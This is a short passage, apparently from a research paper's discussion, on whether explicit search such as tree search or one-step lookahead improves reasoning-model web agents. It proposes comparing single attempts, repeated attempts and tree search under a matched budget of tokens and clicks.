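The effect of explicit search on the newest reasoning models is still unclear. Agent Alpha's gain with GPT-5 mini shows that search can help a model that already reasons before it acts. Miyamoto and colleagues turned off their largest model's reasoning mode because it used so much of the token budget, which means their results don't address this question. Liu and colleagues tested one-step lookahead with GPT-5.4 but had no control in which the model thought again without lookahead. A convincing test would compare one long attempt, several full attempts and a tree search, each with the same number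 of tokens and clicks, on tasks that a model such as GPT-6 Astra still fails.
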